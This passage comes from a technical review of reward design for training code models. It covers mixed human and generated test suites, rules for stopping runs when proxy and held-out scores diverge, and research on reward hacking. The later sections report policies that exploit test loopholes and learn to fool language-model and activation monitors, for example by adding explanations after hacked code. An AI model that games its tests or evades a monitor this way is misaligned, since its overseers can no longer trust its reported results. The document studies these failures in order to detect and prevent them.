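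Their rule also avoids part of the problem with averages. In the group of four above, the faulty programs would earn 0.09 and the correct one 1.1, so the faulty ones would get an advantage of −0.44. But when no program passes every test, keeping the partial reward small makes no difference, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. In a group of three faulty programs and one that crashes, each faulty program gets an advantage of +0.58, the same as under a plain average.

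### Recalibrating with ten labelled problems

Human-written tests can also improve the reward on problems that have none. In one version of ZeroCoder, Fan and colleagues used ten labelled problems, around 1% of the training set, to adjust the selector that picks programs that are probably correct for all the other problems.

That selector, B4, considers different guesses about which programs and tests are correct, and scores each guess against the grid of passes and failures. The score depends on two settings. One expresses how rarely wrong programs are expected to pass wrong tests, and the other how strongly to favour large sets of agreeing programs and tests. The best values change as the policy and its tests improve, so Fan and colleagues recalibrate them before every training step:

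1. The current policy writes programs and tests for the ten labelled problems.
2. B4 picks a program for each problem under each of 80 combinations of settings.
3. The official tests show which combination picked a correct program most often.
4. B4 uses that combination to calculate rewards for the next step.

This takes about 2% of each step's time. The table shows average accuracy on the four coding benchmarks. The fixed selectors in the third column also had the ten labelled problems, but only as a source of reward.

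| Model | Before training | Best run without labels | Fixed selectors, ten labelled problems | Recalibrated | All problems labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 18.0 | 20.2 | 18.8–19.7 | 21.1 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.4 | 34.6 | 32.5–33.8 | 35.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 34.7 | 39.8 | 35.0–37.4 | 42.2 | 43.2 |

Recalibration gave the best result short of full labels for all three models, and for Qwen3-4B it scored slightly higher than full labels. Simply adding ten labelled problems to the reward had no reliable benefit. With one fixed version of B4, the largest model scored 39.8 without the labelled problems and 37.1 with them. Ten correctly labelled problems are unlikely to do that much harm, so results probably vary by a few points from run to run. Recalibration's 2.4-point lead over the best run without labels is therefore less certain for any one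 model than the finding that it came out ahead on all three.

Using 50 or 100 labelled problems instead of ten made little difference. This is somewhat surprising, because with ten problems the success rate can take only 11 values, so many of the 80 combinations must tie. Presumably many combinations work about equally well, and ten problems are enough to rule out the bad ones.

The ten problems also directly supplied reward for both programs and generated tests, so they were not held out. The noise rate on the 300 sampled training problems is a better check, and recalibration kept it consistently lower than the fixed selectors did.

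### Using trusted tests to reward generated ones

Trusted tests can also help train a model to write better tests. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (Nunez and Najafirad, 2026) uses a method called CoVer to train one model to write both programs and tests. A program's reward is the share of ground-truth tests it passes. A generated test earns reward if its results help predict that share, so a test that every program passes earns nothing.

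For each problem, the model writes 16 programs. Let $y_i$ be the share of ground-truth tests that program $i$ passes, and let $E_i$ be 1 if it passes the generated test and 0 if it fails. The generated test's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} I(E; y) & \text{if } \text{Cov}(E, y) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The covariance condition excludes tests that bad programs tend to pass and good ones tend to fail.

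If four programs have $y$ values of 1, 1, 0 and 0, a test that only the two good programs pass gets a reward of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If one bad program also passes, the reward is 0.22. A test that only the two bad programs pass also has a mutual information of 0.69, but it gets no reward because its covariance is negative.

The estimate is less reliable when the programs all have different scores. If $y$ is 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, a test that only the first and third programs pass earns 0.69, the same as a test that only the best two pass. Each value of $y$ occurs only once, so $y$ perfectly predicts any pattern of results, and only the covariance condition separates good tests from bad ones. This matters less when many programs share a score, for instance because they fail everything.

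Nunez and Najafirad trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 350 steps on 4,500 CodeContests problems and measured its average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 30.18% |
| Programs only, no test writing | 33.51% |
| Tests rewarded if every correct program passes them | 33.91% |
| CoVer, with $y$ reduced to pass or fail | 34.75% |
| CoVer | 35.94% |

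More than half of the improvement came from training on ground-truth tests alone. Learning to write tests added another 2.4 points when the reward favoured informative tests. A simpler test reward added only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance, since two independent CoVer runs differed by 0.61 points.

In CoVer, generated tests never affect a program's reward. They can only help indirectly, because the same model learns to write both programs and tests. CoVer therefore avoids false positives from generated tests, but like CURE, it needs ground-truth tests, at least one for every training problem.

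### Adding generated tests to an existing suite

Developers more often do the reverse and add generated tests to a suite they already have. If a program must pass every test, adding tests can lower but never raise the share of wrong programs that pass (the false-positive rate) and the share of correct programs that pass (the true-positive rate). The measure $J$, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, improves if the false-positive rate falls by more than the true-positive rate. If new tests cut the lenient suite's false-positive rate from 0.3 to 0.1 and its true-positive rate from 0.98 to 0.85, $J$ rises from 0.68 to 0.75. If they instead cut the true-positive rate to 0.75, $J$ falls to 0.65.

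Chambon and colleagues added generated tests to problems from CodeContests, some of whose original tests are altered copies. For each problem, a language model wrote ten programs that generate inputs, and the researchers drew 15 candidate tests from each program. They kept a test only if human-written solutions agreed on the output, and removed tests that caused too many timeouts or errors. This produced 430,215 additional correctness tests for 2,723 problems. They trained three models for 10,000 steps on about 1,000 of the problems, with and without these tests.

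| Model | New CodeContests problems, original tests | With added tests | LiveCodeBench, original tests | With added tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.5 | 46.7 | 44.2 | 42.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 54.8 | 56.4 | 52.7 | 50.7 |
| CWM 32B | 69.8 | 71.5 | 56.4 | 55.3 |

All three models improved on new CodeContests problems and got slightly worse on LiveCodeBench. The CodeContests score uses the same kind of generated tests as the training, which favours the models that trained on them. The LiveCodeBench scores are more independent, but each drop is small compared with the uncertainty from a benchmark of this size. The researchers also ignored time limits on LiveCodeBench, so those scores don't reflect any improvement in program speed. The extra tests helped the models pass more tests of that kind, but it is uncertain whether they made the programs more correct in general.

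RobustTests, the method in *Robust Code RL*, also adds generated tests to an existing suite, CodeContests+. That suite was already model-generated, so this isn't a mixture with human-written tests. A language model first writes nearly correct programs that pass some of the existing tests but not all. It then writes new tests to catch those programs, and a reference solution supplies the expected outputs. The method groups tests that catch the same faulty programs and picks from every group.

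Models trained with an all-or-nothing reward and about 40 tests per problem scored 65.4% on LiveCodeBench with the original tests and 67.8% with both the new tests and the selection step. Either change alone gave about 66.9%. Choosing tests that catch different mistakes therefore seems to help even when the number of tests stays the same.

An automatic validator rejected about 30% of the roughly 200 raw tests per problem, but manual inspection found that about 10% of the accepted tests were still invalid. If each accepted test had an independent 10% chance of rejecting a correct program, such a program would pass all 40 tests only about 1.5% of the time, and training with an all-or-nothing reward could hardly have worked. Either the invalid tests were concentrated in a few problems, or correct programs often gave the same answer as the reference solution even on invalid inputs.

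### The missing comparison

None of these studies varies the share of human-written tests while keeping the total number fixed. UTRL and Code-A1 come closest, but they compare suites that each come from a single source, and models may have written Code-A1's "human" tests. We therefore don't know whether replacing two of 20 generated tests with human-written ones gives most of the benefit of replacing all 20, or almost none of it.

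An experiment to answer this would need several hundred problems with at least 30 human-written tests each. Researchers would hold out ten of these per problem and build reward suites of 20 tests, of which 0, 2, 5, 10 or 20 are human-written. They should check the expected outputs of all the tests against the same reference solutions. Otherwise, the human-written tests might do better only because more of them have correct expected outputs, and developers could correct the generated tests without adding human-written ones.

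Every mix should use the same problems, starting policy and number of steps. At regular intervals, the researchers would record the proxy reward, the gold score and the reward's precision on the training problems, and accuracy on new ones. The rule for combining test results could easily change the outcome, so they should also repeat at least the mix with two human-written tests under an average, an all-must-pass rule and a gate.

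The main obstacle is the number of runs required. Chambon and colleagues estimate that the score of a single run with their 7-billion-parameter model has a 95% interval of about ±1.4 points from training randomness alone. With that much variation, researchers would need about eight runs per mix for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. Testing five mixes under one rule would therefore take 40 runs.

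Suites with the same number of tests can also differ in cost. If one human-written test costs as much as 50 generated ones, a developer with a fixed budget is choosing between two human-written tests and 100 generated ones. A second set of runs could compare suites of equal cost.

A first step that would take much less compute is to sample programs from the untrained policy and score them with every combination of mix and rule. This would show how many wrong programs each combination accepts and how many correct ones it rejects. It could rule out the worst combinations before the 40 training runs, though it would not show which errors the policy would learn to exploit.

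## Stopping a run when the scores diverge

Even a mixed reward suite can miss faults that the policy learns to exploit, so developers also need a rule for when to stop a run. They should choose the rule before training starts, because anyone watching the scores can find a reason to wait for one more checkpoint.

### Four rules on one run

Four rules seem reasonable:

- **Highest score:** finish the run, then keep the checkpoint with the highest held-out score.
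- **Gap:** stop when the gap exceeds 15 points.
- **Precision:** stop when the precision of the reward falls below 70%.
- **Opposite directions:** stop when the proxy reward has risen and the held-out score has fallen at $k$ checks in a row, here with $k = 2$.

The table applies them to made-up results for 200 training problems, with one program per problem at each checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | Proxy reward | Held-out score | Pass both suites | Gap | Precision | Rule that picks it |
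|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 34% | 4 | 85% | |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 42% | 5 | 84% | |
| 3 | 60% | 52% | 49% | 8 | 82% | |
| 4 | 64% | 51% | 49% | 13 | 77% | |
| 5 | 74% | 57% | 56% | 17 | 76% | Gap |
| 6 | 80% | 60% | 59% | 20 | 74% | Highest score |
| 7 | 88% | 58% | 57% | 30 | 65% | Precision |
| 8 | 94% | 49% | 49% | 45 | 52% | Opposite directions |

The rules stop the run at different checkpoints. The gap rule stops it while the policy is still improving, 3 points below the peak held-out score. The precision rule stops it one check after the peak. The opposite-directions rule stops it only after the held-out score has fallen by 11 points, so the rule is of little use unless the developer has saved checkpoint 6. Setting $k$ to 1 would have been worse, because the run would have ended at checkpoint 4 after a 1-point drop, a difference of only two programs.

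The thresholds are arbitrary too. A gap threshold of 10 points would have stopped the run at checkpoint 4, and one of 25 points at checkpoint 7.

The highest-score rule picks the checkpoint at the peak in Gao's curves. It doesn't use the reward, so it also detects declines unrelated to the tests, such as the one after the fourth round of Batjargal and Tomuro's run with only the test reward. But we can't tell that a score is the highest until later scores come in, so the rule can choose a checkpoint but can't end a run. Gap and precision give earlier warnings, but both can look bad before training begins if the policy is weak and the tests are lenient. Only the opposite-directions rule matches the definition of overoptimization.

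Combining them probably makes sense. A large gap or low precision is a reason to read some programs, and a sustained fall in the held-out score is a reason to stop the run. The saved held-out scores then show which checkpoint to keep.

The time between checks also matters. In the LeetCode runs described earlier, hacks outnumbered correct programs after 80 to 100 steps. With a check every 100 steps and $k = 2$, hacks could outnumber correct programs long before the rule ended the run.

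### How many problems a check needs

For each problem, subtract the held-out result from the result on the reward suite. The difference is 1 if the program passes only the reward suite, −1 if it passes only the held-out suite, and 0 if the suites agree. The average difference is the gap $g$, and the average squared difference is the share of disagreements $D$. On $n$ problems with one program each, the variance of the measured gap is therefore

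$$\frac{D - g^2}{n}$$

Suppose the suites disagree on 15% of 200 programs and the gap in their pass rates is 5 points. Then 20 programs pass only the reward suite and 10 pass only the held-out suite. The standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{(0.15 - 0.0025)/200} \approx 0.027$, or 2.7 points. The 95% interval is therefore about ±5.3 points, so the true gap could be zero. To get the standard error down to one point, the developer would need $0.1475/0.01^2$, or about 1,500 problems.

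Running both suites on the same programs helps a great deal. If scores of 65% and 60% came from separate samples of 200 programs each, the interval around their difference would be about ±9.5 points.

With only 200 problems, some of the decisions in the table were partly luck. At checkpoint 5, the 17-point gap has an interval of about ±6 points, so the true gap could well have been below the 15-point threshold. At checkpoint 7, the 65% precision comes from 176 accepted programs and has an interval of about ±7 points, which includes the 70% threshold. A cautious developer could wait until the whole interval is past the threshold. The gap rule would then stop the run at checkpoint 7 and the precision rule at checkpoint 8.

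The opposite-directions rule is prone to false alarms. Suppose the proxy reward rises steadily while the true held-out score stays flat, and each held-out measurement has its own random error. Any order of three successive held-out scores is equally likely, and one of the six orders has two falls in a row, which triggers the rule when $k = 2$. Over eight checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 67% with $k = 2$ and 17% with $k = 3$.

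Requiring a minimum drop is a better safeguard than a large $k$ because a large $k$ delays the alarm. The variance formula also applies to the change in held-out score between two checkpoints, with $D$ as the share of problems whose result changed. If a fifth of the 200 results changed, the interval is about ±6 points. The 11-point fall from checkpoint 6 to checkpoint 8 is clearly real, but the 3-point rise from checkpoint 5 to checkpoint 6 may be noise.

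More tests per problem can't replace more problems. With 50 held-out tests for each of the 200 problems, the developer has 10,000 test results, but every group of 50 comes from a single program. If the score is the share of tests passed and the results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, then $t$ tests are worth only

$$\frac{t}{1 + (t-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, 50 tests are worth about two. With an all-or-nothing score, each problem contributes a single result however many tests it has. Extra tests do make that result more trustworthy, because a wrong program is less likely to pass them all, but this reduces bias and not random error.

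Sampling more programs per problem reduces the standard error only up to a point. Suppose that 0.05 of the 0.1475 in the earlier calculation comes from lasting differences between problems and the rest from the random choice of program. Sampling sixteen programs for each of the 200 problems would cut the standard error from 2.7 points to 1.7, and sampling more could not bring it below 1.6. The same 3,200 programs spread over 3,200 problems would give a standard error of 0.7 points. Developers who only want to know about those 200 problems can ignore the differences between problems, but they usually want to know about the whole training set.

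### How repeated checks wear out a suite

Suppose all eight checkpoints were equally good and each score had an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the eight scores would then be about 4 points too high on average. With 100 checkpoints, it would be about 7.5 points too high.

The problem gets harder to correct when each decision depends on earlier results. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a held-out score is a valid estimate only if the model is independent of the held-out data. Once a developer has changed the learning rate because of a score, every later checkpoint depends on the held-out data. They give checking a stopping condition as one example of this kind of reuse.

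An algorithm called Thresholdout limits what the analyst can learn from the held-out data. It compares an average on the training data with the same average on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If they are far apart, the algorithm releases a noisy version of the held-out result, according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018). The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits is at most quadratic in that size. By contrast, an efficient algorithm in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) needs a dataset that grows with the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions require about twice as much data.

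Thresholdout's guarantee doesn't apply directly to a code run. It assumes that the data are independent samples from one source, so that a large difference between the averages indicates overfitting. Generated and human-written tests can differ before training starts, so a difference between their scores may not come from overfitting.

Dwork and colleagues also give an argument that is easier to apply. If any analysis planned in advance has a probability of at most $\beta$ of giving a misleading result, then an analyst who could have seen $N$ different histories of earlier results has a probability of at most $N\beta$. A script that reports only "continue" or "stop" has nine possible histories over eight checks, because it can stop at any of the eight or never. With $\beta$ at 0.1%, the risk is therefore at most 0.9%. A developer who sees how many of the 200 programs passed at every check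 has $201^8$ possible histories, so the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. It's therefore safer to let a script apply the stopping rule and keep the scores hidden until the run ends.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where participants who submit repeatedly may overfit the hidden data behind the leaderboard. Its algorithm, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of 4 points, the held-out scores in the table would appear as 36, 45, 52, 52, 57, 57, 57 and 57. The developer would keep checkpoint 5, which may be just as good as checkpoint 6. Because the Ladder never shows a decline, it can help the developer choose a checkpoint but can't warn them that held-out scores are falling.

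A held-out suite becomes unreliable sooner when several training runs share it. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds and to the inverse cube of the allowed error. If we treat each training run as an account, ten runs need about ten times as many problems as one. Halving the allowed error requires about eight times as many.

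Because repeated use makes the held-out score less reliable, the developer should take the final figure from the sealed suite, run on newly sampled programs. If checkpoint 6 scored 60% partly because it happened to write more correct programs than usual, those same programs would probably pass the sealed suite too and inflate the final figure.

### What stopping achieved in experiments

There is a stopping rule that provably prevents any decline in the true reward, without measuring that reward during training. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive it for cases where the developer knows a limit on how wrong the proxy is. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, which makes it a point in a space, and they treat each reward as a direction in that space. Let $\theta$ be the largest possible angle between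 the proxy reward and the true reward, and $\varphi$ the angle between the policy's current movement and the proxy. The angle between the movement and the true reward could then be as large as $\varphi + \theta$. Once this exceeds 90°, the next step might lower the true reward, so training should stop when

$$\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$$

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of movement, as a fraction of the maximum possible gain. If $\theta$ is 30°, training stops when this fraction falls below one half.

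Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small decision problems, such as crossing a grid, not on code or language models. The true reward rose and then declined in 19.3% of their experiments without the rule and in none with it, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of problem. The rule stops this early because it ends the run when any true reward within the limit might fall, even though most of the others would still be rising. For a code run, the developer would have to estimate $\theta$, probably with a held-out suite, and the guarantee no longer holds if the estimate is too low.

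A held-out score is a more practical basis for stopping, and a small labelled set was enough in one well-documented collapse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without using the correct answers. The model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and each answer that matched the most common one received a reward. The model could get the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every problem, and it eventually learned to do almost exactly that.

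In a run trained on 17,398 competition problems without the correct answers, accuracy on separate test problems at first rose about as fast as in a run that used them. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed as the reward and the KL divergence from the original model suddenly jumped. The model began writing near-random text followed by a stock answer almost unrelated to the problem. A sudden jump in reward should therefore prompt an immediate check, even if the next one isn't due for some time.

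Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping a run when its score on a small labelled validation set peaks. They held out 1% of the training problems, about 174, and the checkpoint they selected with this set was close to the best one on all their other test sets. This is good evidence that a small set can detect a collapse, but a set of that size could easily miss a slow decline of two or three points. Mathematics answers are also easier to grade reliably than programs, so a held-out suite for code would have errors that this validation set didn't.

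### Deciding when hacking began

A held-out score can peak and then fall for reasons other than the policy exploiting the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore dates the onset of hacking only when two signs appear together. The experiments used instruction-following and health questions, not code. A language model scored each answer against a list of criteria (a rubric), and the researchers added a bonus of up to 0.5 for answers that fit a planted bias, such as a preference for self-praise. The gap was the difference between the scores with and without the bonus.

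The onset is the first step at which the gap and the share of high-scoring answers that use the shortcut both reach their thresholds. The researchers averaged both measures over five steps to reduce noise. They tried three thresholds for the gap, from 0.08 to 0.12, and four for the share, from 15% to 30%. They used the most common of the 12 resulting onsets as the reference.

Six of their eight runs developed hacking, with reference onsets between steps 68 and 478. In one run, all 12 pairs of thresholds gave onsets within 4 steps of each other, but in another the onsets ranged from step 301 to step 443. In that second run, the model gradually learned a bias towards a particular three-part format. When hacking develops gradually, it has no exact onset, so developers shouldn't read much into the precise step that a rule gives.

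Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looked for the onset using only the training logs and the visible reward. The best version came within 16 steps of the reference onset in five runs and was 82 steps late in the run with the format bias. Simpler monitors that read a few answers from 16 fixed steps found nothing in three of the six runs. A log-reading agent might help developers who have few human-written tests, though the biases in this experiment were simple and the agent had to find only one per run.

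A good rule for code runs would be to stop only if the gap between the scores has widened and a sample of programs contains more hacks than before. But honest mistakes can also lower the held-out score, so a developer should keep the opposite-directions rule as well.

### Predicting the onset before training

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, do study code. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the sampled programs are hacks, and they try to predict it without doing the run. Their data come from 325 runs on LeetCode problems with two loopholes. In one, a program can supply its own evaluation function, as in the earlier LeetCode runs. In the other, it can earn full reward by passing only the examples in the problem statement. For the second loophole, they count a program as a hack only if it passes every example and none of the hidden tests,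 so a partly correct solution doesn't count.

SimHack is a small simulator that keeps three probabilities for each training problem: that the policy writes a correct program, a hack or something else. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of programs from these probabilities and then updates the probabilities, including those for problems outside the batch. The researchers estimated the size of these updates from ten real runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used the simulator to predict when hacking would begin in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight other training set-ups.

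SimHack's prediction of the median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Predicting it from five real runs of the same set-up was off by 23.5%, because onset varies so much from run to run. Both methods had zero error on one of the eight set-ups, probably because most runs there never reached the 50% mark and so received the same default value. Without that set-up, SimHack's average error is about 12.9%, still much lower than the error from using five real runs.

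The share of hacks before training did not reliably predict when the onset came, since a policy that hacked more at first sometimes took longer to reach it. Sampling more programs per problem could make the onset earlier, presumably because the policy produces a rare hack sooner.

Onset, as defined, comes too late to use as a stopping rule, because half the programs are hacks by then. But predicting it could help developers decide when to check more often or which training set-up to choose. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the same problems, and in real training onset came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orderings. The ten small runs used about as much compute as three runs of the larger model, so the simulator saves compute only when there are several set-ups to compare. It also works only for hacks that developers can already detect,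 and it does not cover genuine attempts at a solution that exploit a gap in the tests by accident.

### Responses to divergence

When the scores diverge, developers can stop the run, return to an earlier checkpoint, replace the generated tests or penalise the programs that a detector flags. Stopping and keeping the best saved checkpoint takes the fewest resources and carries little risk. It is the obvious choice if that checkpoint is good enough or the run was nearly over.

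Returning to an earlier checkpoint makes sense only if something else changes too. If training restarts from checkpoint 6 with the same tests, the same wrong programs will earn reward again. Chance may delay the decline, but there is no reason to expect the policy to avoid it. The developer also has to decide how far back to go. Checkpoint 3 scores 8 points lower than checkpoint 6 on the held-out suite, but 11% of its programs pass the reward suite and fail the held-out suite, compared with 21% at checkpoint 6. Going back that far is probably unnecessary if better tests now reject those programs.

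Of these responses, only replacing the tests corrects the reward itself. The developer may not need to repair the whole suite, because a few coding problems can cause much of the trouble, as they did in Zhang's data. If the new tests catch half the false positives at checkpoint 6, the proxy reward drops from 80% to about 70% even though the policy hasn't changed, so the developer has to rescore the saved checkpoints with the new suite.

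There is little direct evidence on replacing tests mid-run. The closest comparison again comes from mathematics. Shafayat and colleagues replaced the answers the model voted for during training with answers it had voted for before training. This made training much more stable, and the model did about as well as with the changing answers. They used the fixed answers from the start, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model recovers once it has begun to exploit its reward. The result suggests that, for code, freezing a suite of generated tests may be safer than letting the policy keep rewriting them, as long as the frozen tests are reasonably good.

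Penalising flagged programs is riskier. Wong, Engels and Nanda tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), using LeetCode problems with the same evaluation-function loophole. The monitor was either a language model that judged the program or a small classifier applied to the policy's internal activity. With a simple penalty, most runs still ended in hacking because the policy learned to fool the monitor. For example, when the monitor was a language model, the share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%.

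Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but increased the policy's incentive to evade the monitor. Dropping flagged programs from training instead of penalising them stopped the policy from disguising its internal activity, but hacking still occurred in some runs. When a language model was the judge, dropping programs was no better than penalising them. Simulated monitors with purely random errors did at least as well as real monitors of similar accuracy, which fits the earlier distinction between random and exploitable errors. The researchers conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance.

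If the developer uses the held-out suite as the detector, its tests become part of the reward, and the developer needs another held-out suite to check whether the penalty worked.

Training on easier problems may delay hacking and collapse. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, hacking appeared in all unmonitored runs on the hard problems and in 60% of those on an easier set, where it began about 70 steps later on average. Shafayat and colleagues avoided the collapse for three passes through the data by training only on the easiest third of their problems. Yet Deng and colleagues found that hacking began earlier when training started with easy problems and moved on to hard ones. They suggest that correct programs are too rare in the harder part of such a run to compete with hacks. If so, keeping some easy problems in every batch may work better than using them up at the start.

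Stopping a run at its peak preserves the best policy that the current tests have produced and prevents further damage while someone looks for the cause. It leaves the faulty reward in place, however, so a developer who stops every run this way will keep meeting the same limit. Programs from after the peak can help find the cause. At checkpoint 8, 90 of the 200 programs pass the reward suite and fail the held-out suite, compared with 42 at checkpoint 6, which gives the developer many more examples to read. Once developers have used those failures to write new tests, they need fresh held-out tests for the next run.
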